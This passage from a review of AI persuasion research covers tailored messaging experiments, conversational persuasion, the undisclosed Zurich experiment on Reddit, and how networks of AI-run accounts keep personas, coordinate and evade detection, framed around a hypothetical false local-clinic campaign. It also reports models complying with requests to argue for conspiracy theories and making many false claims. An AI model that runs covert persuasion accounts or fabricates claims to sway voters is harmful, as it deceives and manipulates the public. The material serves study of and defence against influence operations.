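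| Method | Tailoring cost per voter | Points moved | Total cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic message | none | 5.0 | 2.00 cents |
| Six group versions, all reviewed | 0.15 cents | 5.5 | 1.85 cents |
| One version per voter, no review | 0.8 cents | 5.5 | 1.96 cents |
| One version per voter, all reviewed | 45.5 cents | 5.5 | 10.09 cents |

Group versions are worth making because the cost of six reviews, spread over 1,800 people, is almost nothing per person. Individual versions barely pay for themselves, even without review. If the consultant also has to buy personal data at 2 cents a voter, the generic message becomes the cheapest of the four.

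This assumes the consultant could spend the money on reaching more voters instead. Once everyone within reach has seen the story, tailoring may be one of the few ways left to gain anything, and in a very close race the client might pay a lot for half a point.

### Matching a message to a personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 people. In most of them, people judged messages written for different personalities or moral outlooks, such as one iPhone advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts. People who scored higher on extraversion tended to prefer the extravert version. Overall, 20 of 33 tests found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. But comparing a matching message with a mismatched one doesn't show whether the matching message works better than one that isn't tailored.

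Only the last experiment included generic advertisements. Matz and colleagues recruited 297 people whose personality scores they already had, picked each person's most extreme trait and had ChatGPT write advertisements tailored to it. People whose first advertisement for a weekend in Rome was tailored rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the price gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, the tailored versions did slightly better on both measures, but none of the differences was significant.

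In Britain, Simchon and colleagues used software to score how well ten real political advertisements from Facebook would suit people high in openness (a liking for new experiences). They had 440 people rate how persuasive the advertisements were, then repeated this with 804 more. People gave lower ratings to advertisements whose scores were further from their own openness. In two more experiments, each with about 800 people, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The effect of matching narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-3. For ChatGPT it was significant but less than half as large as for the real advertisements, with ratings falling by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch.

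Simchon and colleagues estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000, meaning that their rating of the advertisement would cross the middle of the scale. They did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the issue, and they had no untailored version for comparison.

Telling people that a message has been tailored seems to do little to protect them. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, people still preferred advertisements that matched their personalities after learning that an AI had written them for particular personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three studies with pop-up warnings on political advertisements.

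### Tailoring political messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailored messages persuade people more than generic ones. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read no message, a generic message, a message tailored to their own characteristics, or one tailored to characteristics they didn't have. GPT-4 wrote the messages in real time, each about 200 words long. For the tailored messages, it received one to nine of ten attributes, which included age, religion, occupation and party. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

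| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the correctly tailored one, though chance could explain the gap. Tailoring a message to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring it to one. On China and NATO, tailoring made the messages significantly less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it, or that GPT-4 represents the beliefs of particular groups poorly. A model might also represent a group's average view accurately but still write in stereotypes, which could put off a Republican who doesn't think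 like the average Republican.

This experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The reported P value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true effect of tailoring could be anything from 3.6 points worse to almost a point better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result, which came from one model and one style of prompt, does not show that AI tailoring can't work.

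Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also compared customised messages with a generic one, on controversial American issues. The customised messages were not clearly more persuasive. All the approaches shifted people's opinions, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

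*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely quoted result in favour of tailoring. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than in a debate with a human without it.

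That figure includes both GPT-4's general skill and the effect of the personal data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than the human opponents', a difference that chance could explain. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 per cent). Salvi and colleagues first reported the difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) changed the value to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and withdrew the claim that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperforms the untailored version.

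The 81.2 per cent figure is still cited as if it measured the effect of tailoring alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and gives it as a reason to tailor the messages from every model it tests. Because all of those messages are tailored, the paper's own experiment can't measure how much tailoring adds.

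### The largest test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the most precise estimate. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

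The researchers tailored the model's replies in three ways. They gave the model each person's starting opinion and written reasons for it; they trained models on conversations labelled with personal data; and they used a second model, also given personal data, to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. On average across the three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect of untailored replies. No method added more than one point in any study.

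Tailoring therefore has a real effect, but it adds only about 5 per cent to what the models achieve without it, half the increase in the Calder Mills example. If delivery costs 10 cents a voter, the consultant could afford only half a cent to tailor each message, less than the cost of a single Astra draft.

Hackenburg and colleagues could also compare tailoring with other ways to make a model more persuasive:

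| Change | Points added | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 | Same approach without personal data (8.5 points) |
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 | Leading models of 2025 (10.6 points) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | Prompt to "be as persuasive as you can" (8.3 points) |
| Second model choosing the most persuasive replies, for open models | 2.32 | Same open models without it (7.3 points) |
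| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | Older version of GPT-4o |

The 1.59 figure is projected from the trend across models, and the other figures are measured differences. The second model helped leading commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. But it made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For an operator with little money, this matters more than tailoring, because using an open model also avoids the safeguards on commercial ones.

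Tailoring can only help when different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the bus-ride version moves pensioners by 6 points and parents by 5, while the Sunday-night version moves pensioners by 4 and parents by 5.5. With equal numbers of each, sending everyone the bus-ride version gives an average of 5.5 points. Sending each group its best version gives 5.75, a gain of a quarter of a point. If the bus-ride version were best for both groups, the gain would be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues see the small gain they found as support for theories that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

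### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what tailored messages are compared with. Tailoring appears most effective when the comparison is a message written for the opposite sort of person, as in most of the personality experiments, or an untrained human debater. It appears much less effective when the comparison is a good generic message from the same model. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

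Tailoring also tends to change people's ratings of an advertisement more than their behaviour. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, people rated matching messages as more effective, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally worked better than generic ones. The effect may depend on the subject, though, because people may have weaker opinions about a holiday than about NATO.

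Better data might produce a larger gain. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because experimenters personalise messages in different ways, such as by matching someone's demographics, personality or communication style. But extra data can make the writing worse. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait, so they went back to using a single trait.

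Wrong inferences can cancel the gain from tailoring. Most of these experiments used facts or questionnaire answers that participants supplied themselves, which is better information than a campaign can usually infer from someone's posts. In the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment, wrongly tailored messages moved people only half as far as generic ones. If the same were true in Calder Mills, a correct version would move a voter by 5.5 points and a wrong one by 2.5. One wrong profile in six would then cancel the benefit.

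*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar penalty in two experiments on donations. Falsely tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while correctly tailored appeals did better than generic ones in only one. This is probably because the people who created the messages were a better match for the recipients in that experiment.

Personal data may add less in a conversation than in a single message, because people reveal their objections as they talk and the model can answer them without a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Even the "untailored" conversations in that study were partly tailored in this way, which may be one reason personal data added so little.

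Results from live campaigns are still rare. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports a test on Meta's platforms of advertisements that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote for four demographic groups. The tailored advertisements did not get significantly more engagement than untailored ones. Engagement is a poor measure of belief, but the test included ad delivery, which survey experiments leave out.

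All these results come from older models. The newest models in the *Science* study date from the first half of 2025. Current ones may draw better inferences and write less stereotyped messages, but they are probably better at generic messages too, so the advantage of tailoring may not have grown.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The models in the *Science* study were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with claims that could be checked, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This may be the study's most important result for disinformation, though it has little to do with tailoring. Prompting the models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than prompting them to use storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy in the study. The effect of such prompts may depend on the model, since a later comparison found that they made Claude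 and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

Many of the additional claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. This version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

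The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and tailoring. The persuasive effect would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16 to 30 per cent. Each conversation would then contain roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

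The models produced these falsehoods without being asked to. A campaign worker who sincerely supports a policy and tells a model to argue for it with as many facts as possible could unknowingly spread dozens of false claims.

More persuasion doesn't always mean less accuracy. When the researchers trained open models on examples of successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by almost 5 points with no significant change in persuasiveness. The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims, and may not themselves persuade people. After allowing for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with a larger number of inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either.

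But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so it was a weak test of whether lying works. The conversations were also about policies, where a model can usually find true arguments for either side. The consultant in Calder Mills wants people to believe that the mayor has secretly agreed to close the clinic, and no true facts support that claim.

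## Conversations and networks of AI-run accounts

A resident of Calder Mills who reads that the mayor will close the clinic may object that the county runs it. A post can't respond, but a model running the account can reply within seconds with another claim, possibly also made up, that the mayor has a vote on the county health board. It can return to the subject a week later, still posing as the same retired nurse, and have the same argument with two hundred other residents that evening. Burtell and Woodside (2023) predicted some of these advantages in *Artificial Influence*, noting that a model doesn't get tired, has no reputation to lose, and can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one.

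It is less clear how much a model's ability to reply adds to its persuasive effect. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52 per cent more persuasive than its written messages, but they also let the model make many more claims, which may explain part of the gain. Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that interaction did much more than a single generic message.

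### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

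The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 87 "selected" members of the public were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

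| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and looking at what it would have said in their place. They gained about one point, which could be due to chance.

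The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The models' advantage was that they could write much more in the same time. Answering objections doesn't seem to set them apart, since people do that too.

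Participants were bad at noticing when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. For someone spreading a false story, this matters more than the contest with the debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

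Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the earlier *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained after one month. The consultant in Calder Mills would therefore want these conversations to happen in the last days before the vote.

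### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to have a conversation for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

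Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The two groups differed in more than secrecy, so that gap can't be attributed to secrecy alone. The hidden chatbot had to wait for a relevant topic to come up, and someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets may not mention economic policy for weeks. In the open conversation, everyone discussed the policy throughout. That conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

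Other experiments suggest that telling people an AI is trying to persuade them does little to reduce its influence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the effect. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which every participant argued with a model but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more and argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. The topics were mild, such as the best time of day to exercise, but an account that poses as a person may meet more resistance than one that admits to being a chatbot.

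The main obstacle seems to be getting people to join the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In survey experiments, participants are guaranteed to receive the message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two such experiments that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

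At that rate, a consultant who invited all 30,000 voters in Calder Mills to chat would get 274 conversations. If each one moved a voter by 13 points, the average shift across the town would be 0.12 points. A post that moved its readers by 5 points but reached 8 per cent of the town would shift the average by 0.4 points, more than three times as much.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for chatbots that people open themselves, but it applies less well to an AI-run account in a neighbourhood group, which can bring up the clinic at any time, or to campaigns that contact voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that American campaigns were experimenting with AI texting, mostly to hear from voters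 and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of these effects outside the laboratory, though a covert campaign that worked well would be hard to detect.

### Talking people into false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested lying more directly by using conspiracy theories instead of policies. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. A fact-check in the first three experiments classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

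GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version had about the same effects, so its safeguards made no real difference. The table shows the results for each model when it was told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
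|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a company can apparently build a model that resists such requests. The other three newer models complied in at least 88 per cent of conversations. Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude and was less persuasive, although the two differ in many other ways.

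Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about two-thirds when it argued for a theory, but hardly changed its effect when it argued against one. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model gathered facts and ended up rebutting the theory. In the others, it could still mislead by "paltering", arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations, where a claim-by-claim fact-check would find little to correct, raised belief by about 11 points.

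Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people, compared with 7 per cent for arguing in favour. A correction straight after the conversation lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers corrected everyone they had deceived, while a deceived resident of Calder Mills would have to come across a correction by chance.

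People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. The proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it, and that rise could be due to chance. This is a problem for any campaign that relies on residents to spread its story.

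It's hard to say how far these results apply to the clinic story. The participants began unsure and picked theories that already had a following, so the models could draw on years of other people's arguments. Everything about the clinic would have to be invented, and a resident can telephone the clinic and ask. The consultant might do better by only raising doubts about the mayor, which may be enough to keep some supporters at home. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not make anyone more confident.

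### How a network of AI-run accounts works

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless a program stores it. An operator who wants a lasting account therefore writes a program that stores a persona (age, job, street, opinions, turns of phrase) and a record of what the account has posted and to whom. Before each new post, the program picks the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. An account posing as a retired nurse can then refer in May to a daughter it mentioned in March. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, notes that models often lose coherence over long interactions because their memory is limited. Newer models can take in much longer records, so this is probably less of a problem now.

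An operator with several accounts can divide the work. One copy of the model reads the town's groups and lists what people are discussing. Some accounts start threads and others agree with them. One might object politely, then pretend to be persuaded by the others. Another copy checks drafts for contradictions. They all work from the same goal, such as convincing residents near the clinic that its closure is settled, but each account posts in its own voice. The program collects replies, likes and deletions and adjusts the instructions, for example by dropping a phrase that moderators keep removing.

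In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a network of AI-run accounts a swarm if it meets five conditions. The accounts keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varying tones, adapt in real time, need very little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Using little human review saves the most money, since review makes up nearly all the cost of a post, but it also makes the accounts more likely to be detected. Suppose one unreviewed post in 200 reveals that its account is AI-run, perhaps by contradicting an earlier post. An account that posts ten times a day would then have a 22 per cent chance of lasting a month, so about nine of the consultant's forty accounts would survive. An investigator who found one account could also find the others more easily if they kept supporting each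 other.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich operated AI-run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users did not know about the accounts. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

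The accounts took on personas, including a male rape victim who played down his trauma and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*. A second model scanned users' profiles to personalise the replies. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which won 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Forum users award deltas to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* carried the widely repeated claim that the AI posts were "three to six times more persuasive" than people's.

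The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it afterwards. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. No users had consented, and some had discussed painful subjects with invented victims. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the results would not be published. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had run an acceptable study with an offline archive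 of the same forum.

The experiment is weak evidence about persuasion. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to hear the other side, and they award a delta when they say their view has changed, but nobody checked whether the change lasted. The human commenters were not a proper control group, because nobody had assigned them to threads or given them a reason to try hard, and some may only have left a quick question. The invented life stories may also explain some of the AI accounts' success, and a person who told the same lies might have won as many deltas.

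The experiment is more informative about detection. No user flagged the accounts while it ran, according to Dataconomy, so the comments passed as human in a forum full of people practised at arguing. But Reddit's automated filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the owners, according to a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata. These accounts averaged only about three comments a week each. If the consultant lost accounts at the same rate, he or she would need to start with about 105 to end up with forty.

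The archive of the accounts' comments later became public, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed how the accounts performed identities and signalled authority. The accounts were not a swarm, since people approved what they posted and the published descriptions give no sign that the accounts worked together.

### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues start from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as an example of the limits on cost, pace and experimentation that come with human staff, and argue that AI can remove them. But the problem in these figures is mainly the small audience. More posts to the same group would not have fixed it, just as 5,000 posts from the consultant's accounts reach few more people than 200 did.

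They next argue that one operator could run thousands of personas that pass as human. The evidence supports them on the writing, but setting up and keeping the accounts is harder. Pierri describes a surge of new Twitter accounts around the Russian invasion of Ukraine, many of which the platform soon suspended. They stood out for replying too much and being unusually active, and an account built for conversation is likely to do both. An operator can buy or hijack older accounts instead, and Schroeder and colleagues point to sellers who offer manipulation services very cheaply. Account creation therefore adds to the cost of a swarm but probably won't stop a well-funded one. Stricter identity checks would raise the cost further, but they would also shut out people without documents and endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

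Swarms are also expected to escape detection, because older detectors look for accounts that post similar things at similar times. A model can vary the wording and the schedule, but forty accounts with one goal still have to post in the same threads and support the same claim. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for such patterns, and expect attackers to respond by imitating real grassroots movements. Real residents who are angry about a clinic also start posting at the same time and repeat each other, so a strict detector would lead to some of them being silenced.

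To have any effect, the accounts must then win followers in the communities they enter, where they would compete with people who already have an audience. Pierri and colleagues found that about 800 verified accounts produced 35 per cent of the daily reshares of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines on Twitter. It is easier to reach people in a neighbourhood group, because anyone who gets in can post to all its members. A swarm might do best by getting one popular local figure to repeat the story.

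Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve by running millions of small tests and spreading whatever works. A small place can have too few people for such tests. Suppose 2 per cent of readers reply to a post and a better version would raise that to 2.2 per cent. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the swarm would need to show each version to about 80,000 people to detect the difference, and Calder Mills has only 30,000 voters. A national campaign could reach enough people, but the tests would measure replies, which are a poor guide to whether a post changes beliefs.

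The most important premise is that people judge what is true or normal partly by what others seem to think, so many fake accounts that agree could change minds where one would not. The experiments on conversation barely test this premise. The hidden chatbot in the eight-week study was a single voice, and the models that beat the debaters needed about 14 minutes of a paid participant's attention. A fake crowd needs much less, since a resident who scrolls past forty apparent neighbours complaining about the clinic may remember only that everyone seems worried. Nobody has measured the size of this effect on a real platform, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave. They present the harms as conditional, and in a later paper on Africa they found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

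Some of the harms they describe don't depend on persuading a large audience. A swarm could fill websites with false stories for AI companies to collect as training data, which would work even if no people read them. It could also harass a single person. For example, forty accounts could abuse a town clerk every night, each in a different voice and each responding to what the clerk says.

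## How the simulation framework works

Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* that nobody can rerun a campaign on a real platform with fewer accounts or a different story. Outsiders can't test countermeasures there either. If a researcher thinks a limit on near-identical posts would have stopped the clinic story, only the platform's owner can try it.

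Pastor-Galindo and colleagues identify two more practical obstacles. Researchers have few collections of posts labelled by whether they came from a manipulation campaign, and they need human participants to measure a campaign's psychological effects. Deceiving people in their normal online lives to measure those effects would repeat what went wrong in the Reddit experiment.

A simulation replaces Calder Mills with an artificial town. The researcher runs it without the campaign, runs it again from the same starting point with the campaign, and compares the results. A real town can't be reset in this way. Chance affects every run, so each version needs several runs. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) combines six network structures, six ways of responding to a false claim and three levels of amplification, and runs each combination five times,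 for a total of 540 runs with 1,000 simulated users each. The results apply to the real town only if the simulated users behave enough like its residents.

### Users that follow fixed rules

Simulations of this kind are called agent-based models. The program contains many "agents", each following instructions for responding to the others and to its surroundings. The researcher writes the instructions for individuals and then observes how the group behaves. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that agents traditionally act when some measurable value passes a threshold. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes another common method, in which the program chooses each agent's behaviour at random using fixed probabilities.

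Even when people follow simple rules, a small change in one person's behaviour can determine how far a story spreads. Suppose 100 residents all see each other's posts. One will post the clinic story unprompted, another will post it once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to a resident who waits for the other 99. The story then spreads to everyone. But if the resident who was waiting for one post decides to wait for two, the story stops after a single post, although the town's average willingness to post has hardly changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using a crowd on the edge of a riot. It is a good reason to simulate a group instead of multiplying averages as the earlier Calder Mills examples did.

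Researchers were applying such models to disinformation before language models became widely available, as in Beskow and Carley's *Agent Based Simulation of Bot Disinformation Maneuvers in Twitter* (2019). In most of these models, however, a post has no words. The clinic story might be "message 1, persuasiveness 0.3", and the researcher chooses the 0.3. Such a model can't show whether the version about the bus ride would do better than the one about the feverish child, because the result would follow from the numbers the researcher gave them. The Murcia group reviewed earlier work of this kind in *Frameworks, Modeling and Simulations of Misinformation and Disinformation* (2024), and later cited that review to support its view that most simulations rely on static rules and treat the spread of a message as an abstract process.

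With a language model, simulated users can read and write sentences. One with the profile of a retired nurse can object that the county runs the clinic, and another can answer the objection. An early and influential example was Smallville, an artificial town of 25 characters with memories, whose behaviour looked believable both individually and as a group. But every response takes computing power and may be different the next time. It is also hard to say why the model produced a given response, which Pastor-Galindo and colleagues recognise as a problem for designing behaviour that other people can interpret.

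### The proposal

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues posted their proposal in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2024. It is a design on paper. The text announces five connected layers but describes only four:

| Layer | What it contains | What it might contain for Calder Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Descriptions of the users, the network and the disinformation | Profiles of residents, who follows whom, the clinic story |
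| Simulation | The running network, with one module for both attacks and countermeasures | Residents read and post, forty attacker accounts join in, a fact-checker replies |
| Evaluation | Checks on users' thinking, on effects within the network and on whether countermeasures work | How many residents saw the story, and whether the fact-check changed their opinions |
| Exploitation | Links to displays, training platforms and monitoring tools | A practice exercise for the town clerk's staff |

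The evaluation layer also checks simulated users' thinking. For example, a researcher might instruct a simulated user to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The evaluation layer would then test whether that user's posts show it.

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues see five research opportunities in this design. The most basic is the artificial network itself, where each user repeatedly reads, remembers and acts, and every action changes what others read next. Researchers could then fit the network to a particular disinformation scenario, measure an attack's effects, test countermeasures, and train people to recognise manipulation. They could adapt the training to each trainee, and the article contrasts, for example, a teenager voting for the first time with a political influencer who spends eight hours a day on social media.

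The design would also help with the shortage of labelled data. The experimenter decides which accounts are attackers, so every post comes with a correct label. But these labels only record which account wrote a post. A detector trained on them might learn the habits of one language model and then fail on real campaigns. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues say that people would still have to review such data, at least with partly automated help.

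The users, the network and the disinformation each pose an open challenge, and each has to be modelled, simulated and evaluated. It is difficult to write instructions for simulated users that are specific enough to produce a particular kind of person but leave room for unexpected behaviour. The network has to reproduce conversation, sharing and other engagement, and change when an attack or a countermeasure is introduced. To model the disinformation, researchers need to specify a campaign's goal, target population, channels and duration, and then find indicators of its success.

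Defence is less developed than attack. According to the article, countermeasures have no common framework like the one for attacks, although the article takes several countermeasures from DISARM. It also suggests having attackers and defenders take turns, so that a test could include how each side responds to the other.

### The election-fraud example

The proposal builds a custom scenario from three ingredients, and shows them with a case of alleged election fraud:

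- **User attributes** include a user's background, opinions, behaviour and type (person, organisation or bot). The fraud scenario has ordinary citizens, political activists, bots that spread disinformation, and official election accounts.
- **Shared context** is what everyone in the simulation knows or lives through, such as an approaching election, possible irregularities and the political mood.
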